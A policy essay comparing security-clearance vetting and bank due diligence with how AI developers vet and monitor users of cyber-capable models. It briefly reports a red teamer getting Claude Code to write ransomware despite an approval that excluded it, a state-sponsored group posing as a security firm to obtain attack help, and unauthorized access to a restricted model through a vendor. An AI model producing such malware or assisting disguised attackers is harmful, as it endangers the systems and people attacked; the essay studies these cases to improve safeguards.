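The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80% of people being vetted for government work can start before vetting ends, after a preliminary decision based on a clean form, fingerprints and the most informative record checks. That figure includes jobs without access to secrets, and only about half of agencies supplied data.

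A developer would avoid most of this delay because it doesn't send investigators to interview neighbors, but it would suffer more from any remaining delay. A defender who applied for Mythos Preview in April and waited 243 days would have received an answer in December, three versions later. In the meantime, attackers could have used other models against the defender's systems.

Extra checks on owners and past convictions would add some time. Judging by the clearance figures, most of it would probably be spent evaluating the findings, since adjudication now takes longer than the investigation. Developers could reduce that time by sending only unclear cases to senior reviewers. Anthropic gives applicants a lower tier while they wait, which is also sensible and is safer than provisional access to the tier they asked for.

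### The people who leave no record

A defender of the clearance system could object that these cases were picked because they were failures. Teixeira and Williams made the news, but nobody reports on a would-be spy whom the questionnaire deterred from applying. About 4.2 million people had clearances in 2019, and only a tiny share of clearance holders ever face charges for misusing secrets.

The objection is fair for the individual cases, which show how vetting can fail but are too few to show how often it does. It is weaker against the evidence on USIS, because the company's contract required those reviews whether or not the candidates later caused trouble. Delays and inaccurate statements of reasons are also failures in themselves.

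Missing records can also make the system look better than it is. Some misusers are never caught, and Williams kept stealing for three years. Not everyone who decides against applying is dangerous, either. Piquado and colleagues cite the 9/11 Commission's finding that people born abroad or with many foreign relatives had trouble getting clearances, and that some were discouraged from even applying for sensitive jobs, although the intelligence agencies needed their skills.

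DOHA's director told the advisory committee that 98% of clearance applications and reinvestigations end favorably. Vetting may deter most dangerous people from applying, or hardly any dangerous people may have been interested. Choosing between these explanations would require statistical evidence on how cleared and refused people later behave.

AI developers' checks probably deter lying less than clearance vetting does. Lying on the government's questionnaire is a federal crime, and a candidate who loses a clearance may lose their career. Someone who lies to an AI company mainly risks losing an account, and may be able to apply again under another name.

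A clearance agency usually loses sight of the candidates it rejects, but AI developers can learn something about the applicants they refuse trusted access, because those applicants can often keep using the general model. If many of them go on to request help with attacks that the safeguards block, the refusals probably stopped some people who would have misused the access. If almost all of them go back to patching their own code, the criteria are too strict.

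## How banks rate a customer's purpose and risk

Everyone who needs a top secret clearance goes through much the same investigation, whereas a bank spends more effort on customers it considers riskier, which regulators call the risk-based approach. After confirming a customer's identity, the bank records why they want the account, predicts their normal activity, rates their risk, and chooses simplified, standard or enhanced due diligence.

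### Purpose and expected activity

A $9,000 cash deposit is ordinary for a restaurant but strange for a software consultant, so a bank can judge the deposit only if it knows the customer's business. According to the FFIEC manual for American bank examiners, banks ask customers about their business partly to help decide which transactions are potentially suspicious.

European rules will soon be more specific. AMLA, the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority, published its *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards under Article 28(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2026) for comment in February. The draft lists five subjects on which a bank must obtain information where necessary: the reason for the account, the expected amount of activity, the source of the money, its destination, and the customer's business or occupation. One item on each subject can be enough. For the destination, the bank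 could record either the type of recipient or the country. AMLA's final report of September 30 contains a revised version, which the authority planned to submit to the European Commission for adoption.

The bank turns the answers into an expected-activity profile, a short description of what it would consider normal for this customer. A bakery's profile might include $40,000 a month in card payments, wages for six people, regular bills from a flour supplier and no foreign transfers. If the bakery then sent $60,000 to Cyprus, the bank would have reason to ask why.

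An AI developer could build a profile the same way. Suppose Ridgeway, the invented testing firm from the ownership example, applies for access to a model that can write exploits.

| What a bank asks | What a developer could ask | Ridgeway's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why do you want the account? | What security work do you plan? | Testing clients' web applications and proving which flaws an attacker could exploit |
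| How much activity do you expect? | How many tests, and by how many people? | About three tests a month, by four named testers |
| Where does the money come from? | Who commissions and pays for the work? | Retailers and private clinics, under written contracts |
| Where will the money go? | Which systems will you test, and who receives the findings? | Only systems listed in a contract; only that client |
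| What is your business? | Which tools and techniques do you use? | Standard web-testing tools; no malware and no industrial equipment |

If a Ridgeway account later asked for an exploit against a water plant's controls, the request would clearly not fit. The questions about who pays and who receives the findings are especially useful because the answers could reveal that a firm works for someone the developer would refuse. Neither Anthropic's list of things to prepare nor OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, a help page from mid-2026, includes a request for the names of an applicant's clients.

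Security work is irregular. A firm that responds to break-ins may do nothing for two weeks and then analyze malware all weekend. If its profile is too narrow, the developer will keep questioning honest work, but a profile as broad as "security research" rules out almost nothing. The developer could let users add new kinds of work with a one-sentence explanation, and review only the additions that raise the risk. OpenAI also tells organizations to reserve a separate workspace for internal security work, which makes a profile easier to write because it doesn't have to cover customer-service chats and other ordinary traffic.

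In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, a blog post from April, the red teamer Helton (2026) argues that Anthropic's program already works like a bank's due diligence because it blocks commands that depart from a baseline. The comparison is useful but gives the program too much credit, because a bank's baseline describes one customer, while Anthropic's published rules cover everyone with a given approval. The rules also didn't always hold. Helton was approved for dual-use work within a few days of registering, and although the approval excluded ransomware, Claude Code wrote it for him anyway. Anthropic has since replaced that version of the program with the three-tier one.

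### How a score works

Banks commonly rate the customer, the product, the countries involved, and the channel (how the customer deals with the bank). They usually rate someone who comes into a branch as lower risk than someone who applies online through an agent. According to FFIEC's *Customer Due Diligence*, a bank may give some factors more weight than others, and the activity it expects in the account can also be a key factor.

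Many banks combine the ratings into a single score by multiplying each rating by its weight and adding the results. This example uses two customers and invented ratings from 1 (low risk) to 5 (high risk). The first customer is a long-established charity that pays for clinics in Yemen and banks at a branch. The second is a recently founded used-car dealer that takes a lot of cash, sells only to local people and opened its account online. In this example, the bank applies simplified checks to customers who score below 2, enhanced checks to those who score 3 or more, and standard checks to those in between.

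| | Charity | Car dealer |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | 2 | 4 |
| Product | 3 | 3 |
| Geography | 5 | 1 |
| Channel | 1 | 3 |
| **Score with equal weights (25% each)** | **2.75** | **2.75** |
| **Score with 40% on geography, 20% on the rest** | **3.2** | **2.4** |
| **Score with 40% on customer, 20% on the rest** | **2.6** | **3.0** |

With equal weights, the two customers get the same score and the same standard checks, although they have almost nothing in common. Changing the weights changes the result, even if the customers stay the same. If the bank gives geography more weight, only the charity has to go through enhanced checks. If it gives more weight to the customer's own characteristics, only the dealer does.

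None of these weights is obviously wrong, and the bank has little evidence for choosing between them because it rarely learns how often charities and car dealers like these launder money. The weights are therefore mostly a matter of judgment, although a score of 2.75 looks like a measurement. The total also doesn't show that the bank needs to find out who receives the charity's money in Yemen and where the dealer's cash came from.

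A weighted score prevents one bad mark from deciding a customer's rating. Under European guidelines from 2021, an isolated risk factor does not necessarily move a customer into a higher or lower risk category, according to PayTechLaw's *Revised EBA guidelines on money laundering and terrorist financing risk factors*. JD Supra, a legal news site, reports that American examiners' guidance says no type of customer automatically presents a higher risk. FDIC (2024), a statement from US bank regulators, adds that banks need not take extra due diligence steps for any particular type of customer.

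An AI developer could rate the applicant, the access tier, the countries involved and the way the application arrived. The tier should probably count most, because it determines how much harm a misuser could do. Country should count much less, since citizenship and location are weak evidence about an individual. Some facts, such as authorization, should be pass-or-fail requirements instead of parts of the score. If Ridgeway has excellent certificates and ten years of good references but no permission to test a particular hospital, the certificates and references should not make up for the missing permission.

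### Simplified, standard and enhanced checks

Simplified due diligence covers every part of the process, but in less depth. For low-risk customers, EU law lets a bank collect less information about purpose and take up to 60 days to verify identity. Under AMLA's February draft, the bank would still have to understand how the customer intends to use the product and, where relevant, the value of the transactions and the source of the money.

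In enhanced due diligence, the bank mainly gathers more evidence. It may ask about the customer's main clients, contracts and business partners to check whether the customer has described its business truthfully. It can ask for tax declarations, audited accounts or a contract of sale to establish that the money comes from a lawful source. It can also look into the customer's reputation and consider whether the reason given for a transaction is credible.

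The American rules may change soon. On November 17, FinCEN proposed revising its due diligence requirements, and the head of the FDIC, which supervises and insures banks, said the change would give banks more flexibility to concentrate on the greatest threats (FDIC, 2026).

AI developers also ask for more evidence from applicants who want offensive access, but it mostly concerns skill and account security. Very little of it shows whether the stated purpose is true, which a bank would check by asking to see the contract.

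### Proving that the owner agreed

OpenAI allows trusted users to test only systems that they own, operate or have explicit permission to test. It doesn't list any proof of permission that applicants must supply. Like OpenAI, Anthropic relies mainly on the applicant's word.

An attacker can easily fake a statement of purpose by copying the vocabulary of a real testing firm, and a general model can write a convincing test plan in a minute. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a state-sponsored group had posed as a security firm doing defensive testing to get Claude's help with its attacks. Better questions on a form would probably not have stopped the group, because it could have prepared better answers. Independent evidence of authorization would have been harder to supply, because it has to come from the owners of the systems under attack.

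For Ridgeway, the check could work like this:

1. Ridgeway submits the part of its contract that names the client, the systems and the dates of the test.
2. The developer looks up the client's security contact on the client's own website, without using any phone number or email address from the application.
3. The contact confirms the permission. Alternatively, the client publishes a code from the developer in its domain's public records, which normally only someone who controls the domain can do.
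4. The permission lapses on the last day of the test.

Without the second step, a fraudulent applicant could supply a friend's phone number. Someone who had already broken into the client's systems might still be able to publish the code, so the developer should also speak to a person when the target is sensitive. In bug bounties, the published rules can replace the contract.

Real tests would complicate this. A client may rent its servers from a cloud company that has its own rules on testing. Testing firms often promise not to reveal their clients' names, so an outside verification company could keep the names and tell the developer only that the owner has agreed. A company may not be able to answer email safely during a break-in, so the developer should not require proof of the owner's agreement for defensive incident response.

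The larger difficulty with proof of authorization is that many owners run the same software. An attacker could set up a server with a popular email program, authorize a test of it, and have the model write an exploit that may work on every other server running that program. The authorization would be real, but it wouldn't protect those other servers. Proof of authorization is much more useful when the model has to work inside a particular network, for example by scanning its machines, trying stolen passwords or moving from one computer to another. For exploits against widely used software, the developer has to rely more on who the applicant is and what the applicant does with the results.

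Legitimate researchers also test copies of software on their own machines, usually without needing anyone's permission. An AI developer that always required a letter of permission from an owner would stop much of this work, including research that leads to fixes. The developer could instead require the letter only for live systems that belong to someone else.

### Ratings as a formality

Some financial firms treat risk assessment as a formality. In 2025 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reviewed how several kinds of firm, including building societies and payment companies, assessed the risks of their business and their customers. HSF Kramer's *FCA findings on risk assessment processes and controls* reports that most had assessed the risks to the whole business, but few had quantified those risks or tailored the assessment to what they did. Some could not adequately explain how they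 managed the risks they identified. Others called themselves low risk without enough detail or evidence, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA findings of risk assessment processes and controls in firms* (2025).

A firm should use its assessment of the business to work out which factors matter in rating customers, so a weak assessment leads to weak ratings. The field experiments on banks are also consistent with this, since the banks hardly changed their replies to riskier customers.

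An AI developer could easily make the same mistake by relabeling a bank's template. Its reviewers would then have a rating for every country and type of company, but nobody would have checked whether those ratings were related to hacking. The developer could instead start from the accounts it has already banned for cyberattacks. If most of them belonged to new customers who paid with stolen cards, for example, the score should account for that, even if no bank's template does.

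### When checking costs more than the customer is worth

If an enhanced check on a small charity costs a bank $1,000 a year and the account earns the bank $300, the bank loses $700 a year even if the charity is honest. The bank can avoid this loss by refusing all charities of that kind.

The law firm Davis Polk describes de-risking, the US Treasury's term, as indiscriminately ending or restricting business with whole categories of customers instead of managing each one's risk. The Treasury's *Treasury Department Announces 2023 De-Risking Strategy* (2023) finds that profitability is the primary factor in these decisions, and that it depends partly on the cost of compliance. Nonprofits that work in high-risk countries and small and medium-sized money transmitters are among the customers hurt most. According to Thomson Reuters, banks also told the Treasury that they tend to avoid customers who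 could expose them to more attention from regulators or the police.

The people de-risking harms most may never have applied for an account. A U.S. Treasury official (2023) warned that it blocks humanitarian aid and disaster relief, and interferes with the money migrants send home.

British evidence is similar. The FCA's *UK Payment Accounts Access and Closures* (2024) found that account providers' reasons for refusing or closing accounts included the cost of enhanced due diligence. Whole sectors, including pawnbrokers and defense companies, were often treated as high risk or could not get an account. Charities repeatedly told the FCA that whenever one signatory changed, banks wanted every signatory to come to a branch. The banks' caution had some justification, since some charities have complicated structures, and one had more than 100 trustees.

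It is hard to say how common de-risking is. The FCA collected figures from 34 firms for *UK Payment Accounts Access and Closures* (2023). In the central range of the data, firms closed up to 3.4% of personal accounts and 6.9% of business accounts, and declined up to 35.7% of applications for basic accounts, according to The Independent's *Key findings in the Financial Conduct Authority's debanking report*. These figures do not measure de-risking. Firms mainly cited inactive accounts and financial crime, and the FCA later traced much of the variation in refusals of basic accounts to how firms kept records and organized applications. Many firms couldn't say how many customers from a particular sector they had turned away, and staff had often recorded the reason only as "other".

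Regulators discourage de-risking, but they have left banks room to do it. According to GRC World Forums, the European Banking Authority has said that anti-money-laundering law does not require firms to refuse entire categories of higher-risk customers. That statement does not prohibit them from doing so. The FCA accepts that, except for basic accounts, a firm may turn down a customer who would be uneconomical to serve. In the United States, the Treasury and the banks spent years blaming each other for de-risking, according to Just Security's *Treasury Is Taking a More Proactive Approach to Bank De-Risking*. Anthropic and the government could likewise blame each other for refusals under Specialized Access, where they review applications together and a refused applicant may not know which of them objected.

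### Who would be refused for the same reason

Independent researchers are probably the closest equivalent to small charities. Suppose a careful review takes a specialist four hours at $100 an hour, or $400 in total. A researcher who pays $20 a month brings in only $240 in the first year. Reviewing a company that spends $200,000 a year might cost twice as much, but the company's spending would cover that within two days.

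Small testing firms have a milder form of the problem. They have fewer certificates and less public information, so a reviewer has to do more work for a smaller customer. Applicants in poorer countries may bring in little revenue and cost a lot to check. The local company register may not be online, an international certificate may cost several months' pay, and the reviewer may not know which local references to trust. If the developer also rates the country as high risk, it counts some of these difficulties twice.

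A developer could defend refusing some groups. Reviewers have limited time, and reviewing a freelancer leaves less of it for a hospital. Someone at an organization also has colleagues who may notice misuse, and the organization has assets it could lose in a lawsuit. These are fair reasons to be more careful with individuals, but they don't show that individuals are more likely to misuse a model. A developer that refuses someone to save reviewers' time should not record the refusal as a security decision.

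Developers could reduce that burden by accepting the same verification, so that a researcher would go through it only once. A national incident-response team could vouch for testers in its country so that a reviewer in San Francisco wouldn't have to judge an unfamiliar certificate, although a team under political control might favor its friends. Developers could also pay for these reviews from their safety budgets, since most of the benefit goes to the people the researchers protect.

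Another solution could be modeled on Britain's basic bank accounts, which have no overdraft. The nine banks that must offer them can refuse an eligible customer only for a few reasons, and people held about 7.4 million of these accounts in June 2023. Anthropic's Defense tier and OpenAI's Blue could serve a similar purpose for people who can't get offensive access, although Blue no longer loosens the safeguards on OpenAI's newest models. The FCA found that banks did a poor job of telling customers about basic accounts, and some bank websites didn't make clear that they were an option. A developer that turns down an independent researcher's request for exploit development access could avoid this problem by offering the defensive tier in the same message.

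## Monitoring users after they are admitted

An initial check covers an applicant only up to the day of the decision. Peter Williams, who sold his employer's exploits to a Russian broker, would probably have passed one before his first sale. Clearance officials and banks therefore keep checking people after admitting them. Officials look for new records about a clearance holder's life, and banks monitor how a customer uses the account.

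### Checking clearance holders

Officials used to reinvestigate clearance holders on a schedule. Jones's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS* cites a 2017 guide that put the interval at six years for top secret clearances and ten for secret ones. Someone arrested a year after a reinvestigation could keep a clearance for years if nobody reported the arrest.

Continuous vetting has replaced most of this. DCSA's *Continuous Vetting* describes automated checks of criminal, terrorism and financial databases and public records. When a check produces an alert, DCSA staff decide whether it is valid and worth pursuing. Investigators then gather the facts, and adjudicators uphold, suspend or revoke the clearance, according to DCSA (2022). The agency is also enrolling contractors' staff in Rap Back, an FBI service that reports new arrests of people whose fingerprints are on file.

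Clearance holders must also report certain events themselves, such as some foreign contacts, and Jones notes that the automated checks did not remove this duty. In April, DCSA's *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026) ended periodic reinvestigations for contractors' cleared staff. These staff must instead submit an updated questionnaire every five years, whatever their clearance level. DCSA reasons that the automated checks work better with current information. A serious alert can still lead to a full reinvestigation.

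About 4.18 million people were under continuous vetting in fiscal 2025, according to DCSA's *Personnel Vetting* (2025). The Performance Accountability Council reports that the checks produce about 1.13 new actionable alerts a quarter for every 100 people enrolled. It also cites DCSA's estimate that problems now surface three years earlier in high-risk positions and seven years earlier in moderate-risk ones. The three-year gain is about what we would expect from replacing reinvestigations every six years, since a problem that began at a random point in that interval would go unnoticed for three years on average. The seven-year gain is longer than the five-year average wait for a ten-year interval, perhaps because reinvestigations ran late.

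Alerts needing review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal 2023 to more than 100,000 in the third quarter of fiscal 2025, according to *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), GAO testimony to Congress. Jones measured the bars on an official chart and estimates that new actionable alerts peaked near 125,000 in the following quarter, then fell to about 50,000. But pending investigations to resolve the harder alerts tripled from 9,000 to 27,000 in a single quarter this year, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*.

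Most alerts seem to matter little. Jamison (2026), in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*, reports that the Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 alerts in a recent quarter, evidently using a broader count than the government-wide figures. The department took 13 days on average to review them and classed 92% as low-risk and 2% as high-risk. A low-risk alert can still be accurate, such as one about a late loan payment, so 92% is not a false-alert rate. But reviewers handled about 50 alerts for each high-risk one. Unresolved alerts have also kept some contractors' employees from moving to new jobs.

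The government knows little about how well continuous vetting works. GAO examined continuous vetting data from seven agencies for one quarter of 2024 and found 86% of it inaccurate or incomplete. The cost of monitoring is also hard to isolate. Czyz reports that the Defense Department spent $2.4 billion through fiscal 2024 on a new vetting IT system and the old ones it is meant to replace, and expects to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031, but these figures also cover initial investigations.

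An AI developer could run similar record checks cheaply because it needs far fewer records. Its software could compare users and company owners with sanctions lists every day, and flag a testing firm whose directors change or whose accreditation lapses. A questionnaire every five years would be too infrequent, since Anthropic has replaced its strongest cyber model three times since April. A yearly renewal would work better, in which the firm confirms its owners, staff list and types of clients. Banks offer the better precedent for monitoring what users ask the model to do, which none of these checks would reveal.

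### From a payment to a report

The Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts*, which TD Bank accepted as part of its guilty plea in 2024, describes how large banks monitor transactions. Software checks them against a set of rules called scenarios. One rule might look for more than $10,000 in deposits over five days, and another for a sudden change in a customer's behavior. When transactions meet a rule's conditions, the software raises an alert. An analyst reviews it and decides whether to dismiss it, pass it on for investigation or have the bank file a confidential suspicious activity report with FinCEN. The bank may not tell the customer about the report. Branch staff can also refer customers who worry them.

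FinCEN received 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, according to its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) attributes 2.19 million of 4.1 million reports in calendar 2025 to banks, savings associations and credit unions; casinos, money transmitters and other businesses also file them. The different 12-month periods probably don't explain the whole gap between the 4.8 million and 4.1 million totals. Ten filers produced about 45% of the reports in fiscal 2024, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025).

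FinCEN counts the reports but not the alerts that analysts dismiss, so its figures can't be used to work out banks' false-alert rate. The figures also don't show the cost of monitoring. Some of the growth in reports may be due to caution, because a bank can face a penalty for failing to report a customer but risks less by reporting too many.

### What TD Bank left out

TD Bank, the tenth largest bank in the United States, had a qualified compliance officer, written policies and monitoring software. But from about 2011 the software left out domestic electronic transfers through the ACH network, most checks and many other kinds of transaction. According to the Department of Justice, the bank failed to monitor 92% of its transactions by number and 74% by value between January 2018 and April 2024. That was 14.6 billion transactions worth $18.3 trillion, though most were presumably harmless.

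The rules for the remaining transactions were poor. The bank added no new rules from 2014 to late 2022 and removed at least nine. It applied the same dollar thresholds to a shop with one owner as to a Fortune 500 company. After introducing Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, the bank screened none of the payments for almost three years. It then added them to two rules meant for wire transfers. Those rules flagged deposits above $10,000 or transfers above $9,000 within five days. Personal customers could move at most $10,000 through Zelle in 30 days, so their payments could hardly ever trigger an alert. Even so, executives told a regulator that the bank was monitoring Zelle.

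Money was a large part of the reason. Executives expected every department's budget to stay flat. The bank spent less on anti-money-laundering work for its American business in fiscal 2021 than in fiscal 2018, while its profits rose by about 26%. Nearly all the changes it made to its rules reduced the number of alerts and the cost of reviewing them. It also mostly stopped threshold testing, in which analysts check activity just below a rule's limit to see whether the limit is too high. From 2018 to 2022 it tested only one of about 40 scenarios this way.

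Employees noticed some of what the software missed. A launderer known to them as David moved about $474 million through the bank with his associates, often by depositing large amounts of cash in other people's accounts. He gave staff more than $57,000 in gift cards. One branch manager told another by email to "shut this down". During 2020, a senior executive regularly received reports that highlighted the network's transactions as outliers. She did not read them carefully because she assumed colleagues were getting them too, but she was the only recipient.

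TD agreed to pay about $1.89 billion in criminal fines and forfeiture, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024), a copy of the Justice Department's announcement. FinCEN added a $1.3 billion civil penalty and found that the bank failed to report thousands of suspicious transactions worth about $1.5 billion. Two other regulators' penalties count toward these amounts, according to ABA Banking Journal (2024), so the total is a little over $3 billion. TD must also accept outside monitors for up to four years.

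David had tried many financial institutions and found TD by far the most permissive, so the case is weak evidence about how other banks behave. But it suggests that criminals look for the bank with the weakest controls, and attackers could choose among AI developers in the same way.

### Reading the requests

A model provider can see misuse directly, while a bank usually sees only the payments that follow from it. This advantage is smaller for users with offensive access, because a filter like the one on Anthropic's Fable model would flag nearly everything a penetration tester sends. The provider needs to distinguish unauthorized tests from authorized ones that use the same words.

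Suppose a tester at Ridgeway, the invented testing firm, has the model try a list of stolen passwords on a clinic's login page. If the clinic's permission expires on Friday, the same request is legitimate on Thursday and unauthorized on Saturday. If Ridgeway has registered the clinic's systems and the dates of the test, software can check the address in the request against that entry and raise an alert on Saturday. A bank's expected-activity profile is much less exact, because it records an estimate, such as a bakery receiving $40,000 a month, rather than the terms of a written permission.

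The comparison fails if the user hides the address or works on a copy of the software at home. The provider then has to rely on weaker signs, such as a web tester's sudden interest in industrial equipment, and should ask the user about them before considering a suspension.

The number of alerts would still be a problem. If 5,000 testers each sent 200 requests a day, and the software wrongly flagged one request in a thousand, reviewers would face 1,000 false alerts daily. Checking each one for ten minutes would occupy about 21 people full time. The provider could reduce the load by grouping all of a user's alerts into one case, which would also make it easier to spot a task that the user has split into harmless-looking pieces.

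TD's experience suggests some easy precautions. A developer should know what share of requests it monitors on each product and cloud platform, and start monitoring any new product before releasing it. Reviewers should regularly read a random sample of conversations that raised no alert, as TD's analysts should have done with transactions just below the thresholds. Managers should not treat a fall in alerts as a success in itself. The developer should cut off access as soon as it decides to remove a user. According to the IRS copy of the announcement, TD allowed more than $5 billion in transactions through accounts it had already decided to close.

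Even a careful developer can monitor only its own models, so it could miss an attack that a user spreads across several developers' models. American banks face the same problem, and section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act partly addresses it by letting registered institutions share information about suspected money laundering or terrorism. FinCEN reports that more than 7,200 institutions have registered, but only about 65,000 suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2025 mentioned such sharing. That is about 1.4% of all suspicious activity reports that year. There are far fewer AI developers, so they might find it easier to agree on what to share, but a mistaken warning could then cause an honest tester to lose access to every major model at once.

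### Keeping the records

A provider can investigate past requests only if it has kept them. Anthropic requires data retention by default for everyone in its verification program, to help it monitor and reduce misuse. It also requires human review of automated safety flags by default. On Google's Agent Platform, customers have to turn on data sharing with Anthropic themselves.

Some organizations are exempt from data retention for the Fable or Mythos models. They may use zero data retention for internal work on every model the program covers. Products that a company builds for its own customers must have retention switched on. The program's rules do not explain who qualifies for an exemption.

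Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude, does not yet support human review of safety flags, so Anthropic admits organizations that use Bedrock to the program only if they have a retention exemption. Anthropic therefore cannot examine the past requests of any organization it admits on Bedrock.

Customers have good reasons to object to retention. A testing firm's requests can contain its clients' passwords, maps of their networks and unrepaired flaws, which the firm may have promised not to share. The AI company's staff might read this material, a court might order the company to hand it over, and a thief who broke in could get material on thousands of targets. The clearance system has already suffered a similar theft. Czyz notes that two breaches at the Office of Personnel Management in 2015 exposed vetting files on more than 22 million people.

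Zero retention also limits monitoring. Software can still screen each request as it arrives, but nobody can later piece together a task that a user spread over several weeks, and the provider cannot trace an exploit used in an attack back to the account that produced it.

Anthropic is preparing a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which would let eligible organizations store the data in cloud infrastructure they control. This would reduce the damage from a breach at Anthropic, and it would suit a hospital mainly worried about one careless employee. It would work less well against a dishonest firm that could delete or alter its own records. To detect any later change, the provider could keep a cryptographic fingerprint of each record, which would reveal nothing useful about the contents. The provider would also need a contractual right to see the records after a serious alert,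 and could treat a refusal as grounds for removal.

### Access that users pass on

Monitoring also has to detect when someone other than the approved user is using an account. The simplest case is a shared login. Anthropic's console counts the people with access at the two higher tiers, including every administrator. If an organization exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose their special access until the number is back within the limit. This count detects extra accounts but not two people sharing one. An alert for logins from two distant cities within an hour would help with that.

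Contractors raise a similar problem, because a company that hires outside testers may want to lend them its access. Anthropic tells the testing firm to apply for its own access, and OpenAI's contract lets customers share access only with their own personnel. Under these rules, the developer has some record of every user's employer, even if it has not checked each user.

Serving clients is harder to control, and banks face much the same problem in correspondent banking. A small bank in Kenya that wants to send dollars may hold an account at a bank in New York, which makes the payments for it. The New York bank usually doesn't know the Kenyan bank's customers, so it relies on the Kenyan bank to have checked them. FATF's standards require the New York bank to first look into the Kenyan bank's business, reputation, supervision and anti-money-laundering controls, and to get approval from senior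 management. If the Kenyan bank's customers can use the New York account directly, the New York bank must also satisfy itself that the Kenyan bank has checked them and can supply information about them on request.

Anthropic's rules on external use follow a similar line between indirect and direct access:

| Arrangement | What the client can do | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| Managed service | Receive finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed | Accepts applications |
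| Constrained product | Use a defensive tool, without directing the model or seeing its raw output | Accepts applications for Defense Access, with retention on |
| Unconstrained product | Use any other product, such as one that lets clients prompt the model | Not yet available |

Each service or product needs its own approval, and a company that serves customers without that approval can lose its place in the program. OpenAI's partner program also does not give clients access to the model.

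Users of some other companies' platforms that run on Claude can get Defense or Red Team Access, but they have to apply to Anthropic, which makes its own decision. This avoids the weakness of correspondent banking, where a careless bank can let in customers that its partner bank would have refused. But it gives Anthropic more applications to review, and would be impractical for a product with a million users.

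For managed services, Anthropic could borrow FATF's rule about supplying information on request. A testing firm would not have to list its clients in advance, so it could keep its promises of confidentiality. But if a test triggered an alert, the firm would have a day or two to identify the client and show that it had permission to run the test. Before allowing any product that lets clients prompt the model, Anthropic should examine how the product's maker checks its users and test those checks with invented customers.

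### The Mythos Preview leak

Anthropic's first restricted release leaked through a route that no customer check would have covered. On April 7, 2026, the day it announced Project Glasswing, a handful of people in a private Discord chat gained unauthorized access to Mythos Preview. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account of the leak. The group got in partly because one member was a third-party contractor for Anthropic, and it still had access when Bloomberg published the story two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a vendor's environment.

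The group apparently did not use the model for cyberattacks. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* reports that the group built simple websites with it. Anthropic had no evidence that the incident affected its own systems. CISA, the US agency that helps protect critical infrastructure, did not yet have access to the model. Some of this information comes from the group itself, which had an obvious interest in appearing harmless.

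If that is accurate, monitoring the content of requests would have found almost nothing, because building a website is not suspicious. Anthropic needed to notice who was using the model. A restricted model should answer only the accounts of named people on a list, and any other account that reaches it should set off an alert, even if its requests are harmless.

David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, which made a leak almost inevitable. This is a good argument for limiting the number of people as well as the number of organizations, as Anthropic now does at its two higher tiers. The incident is not evidence for his other conclusion, that China must already have gained access.

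Those limits apply to customers, but the leak came through a supplier. In the clearance system, a contractor's employee needs a clearance to see classified information, just as an official does. A developer could similarly hold its vendors' staff to the rules for its highest tier, with named users, controlled devices and background checks. It could also give them access to an unreleased model only when their work requires it.

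## Reasons, appeals and other rights after a refusal

Any system of vetting and monitoring will sometimes refuse or remove someone who did nothing wrong. That person needs to learn the reason and explain their side to someone who didn't make the original decision. A defense contractor's employee can usually do both. A bank customer's rights depend on the country, and an applicant for a cyber-capable model has very few.

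The table shows the normal rules. Its clearance column covers contractors' employees, who have the strongest rights.

| | Security clearance | Bank account | Cyber-capable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Written notice before a final refusal | UK: 90 days before closing a newer account. EU: usually two months for a basic account. US: depends mainly on the contract | Anthropic emails its decision; OpenAI shows a result or sends a notice |
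| Reasons | Every allegation, with its guideline | UK and EU: yes, with exceptions for suspected crime. US: no general right | No promise of reasons for a refusal |
| Access to the evidence | The government's file, except classified material | UK and EU: personal data on request. US: reports from screening companies | Nothing in either program's rules |
| Neutral decision-maker | An administrative judge, then a three-member board | UK: an ombudsman. EU: a national complaints body. US: usually only a court | None |
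| Deadline | Mostly for the applicant | UK: eight weeks at most for the bank to answer a complaint | Anthropic: targets for most first decisions. OpenAI: none |
| Remedy | The clearance itself | UK: compensation or other steps the ombudsman orders | Another application |

### From the statement of reasons to the Appeal Board

A contractor employee's case starts when DCSA, the Pentagon's vetting agency, cannot approve the employee and issues a statement of reasons. The employee has 20 days to admit or deny each allegation under oath, though officials can extend the deadline. The employee also chooses between a hearing and a decision on the written record.

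A recent case at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA) shows how slow the written route can be. DCSA issued a statement about drug involvement on May 20, 2025. The applicant answered on September 4 and asked for a decision without a hearing. The government's lawyer submitted the evidence on November 25, so more than six months passed before a judge had a file. The applicant gets a copy of this file and has 30 days to object to it or add documents.

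Applicants who choose a hearing must get at least 15 days' notice. *DOHA Hearings*, a guide on a job board's blog, describes an applicant who got 46 days' notice but then lost the hearing date because of a government shutdown. At the hearing, each side can call witnesses and question the other's. The applicant can bring a lawyer but has to pay for one. The judge then issues a written decision.

Applicants who have a hearing do about 33% better than those who rely on the written record, according to ClearanceJobs' *New DCSA due process and appeals procedure* (2025). If that is a relative difference, a 30% success rate on the written record would correspond to about 40% at a hearing. People with strong cases or good lawyers may be more likely to ask for a hearing, which would explain some of the gap. But a hearing probably helps too, because a judge who doubts that someone has stopped using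 drugs can question them about it.

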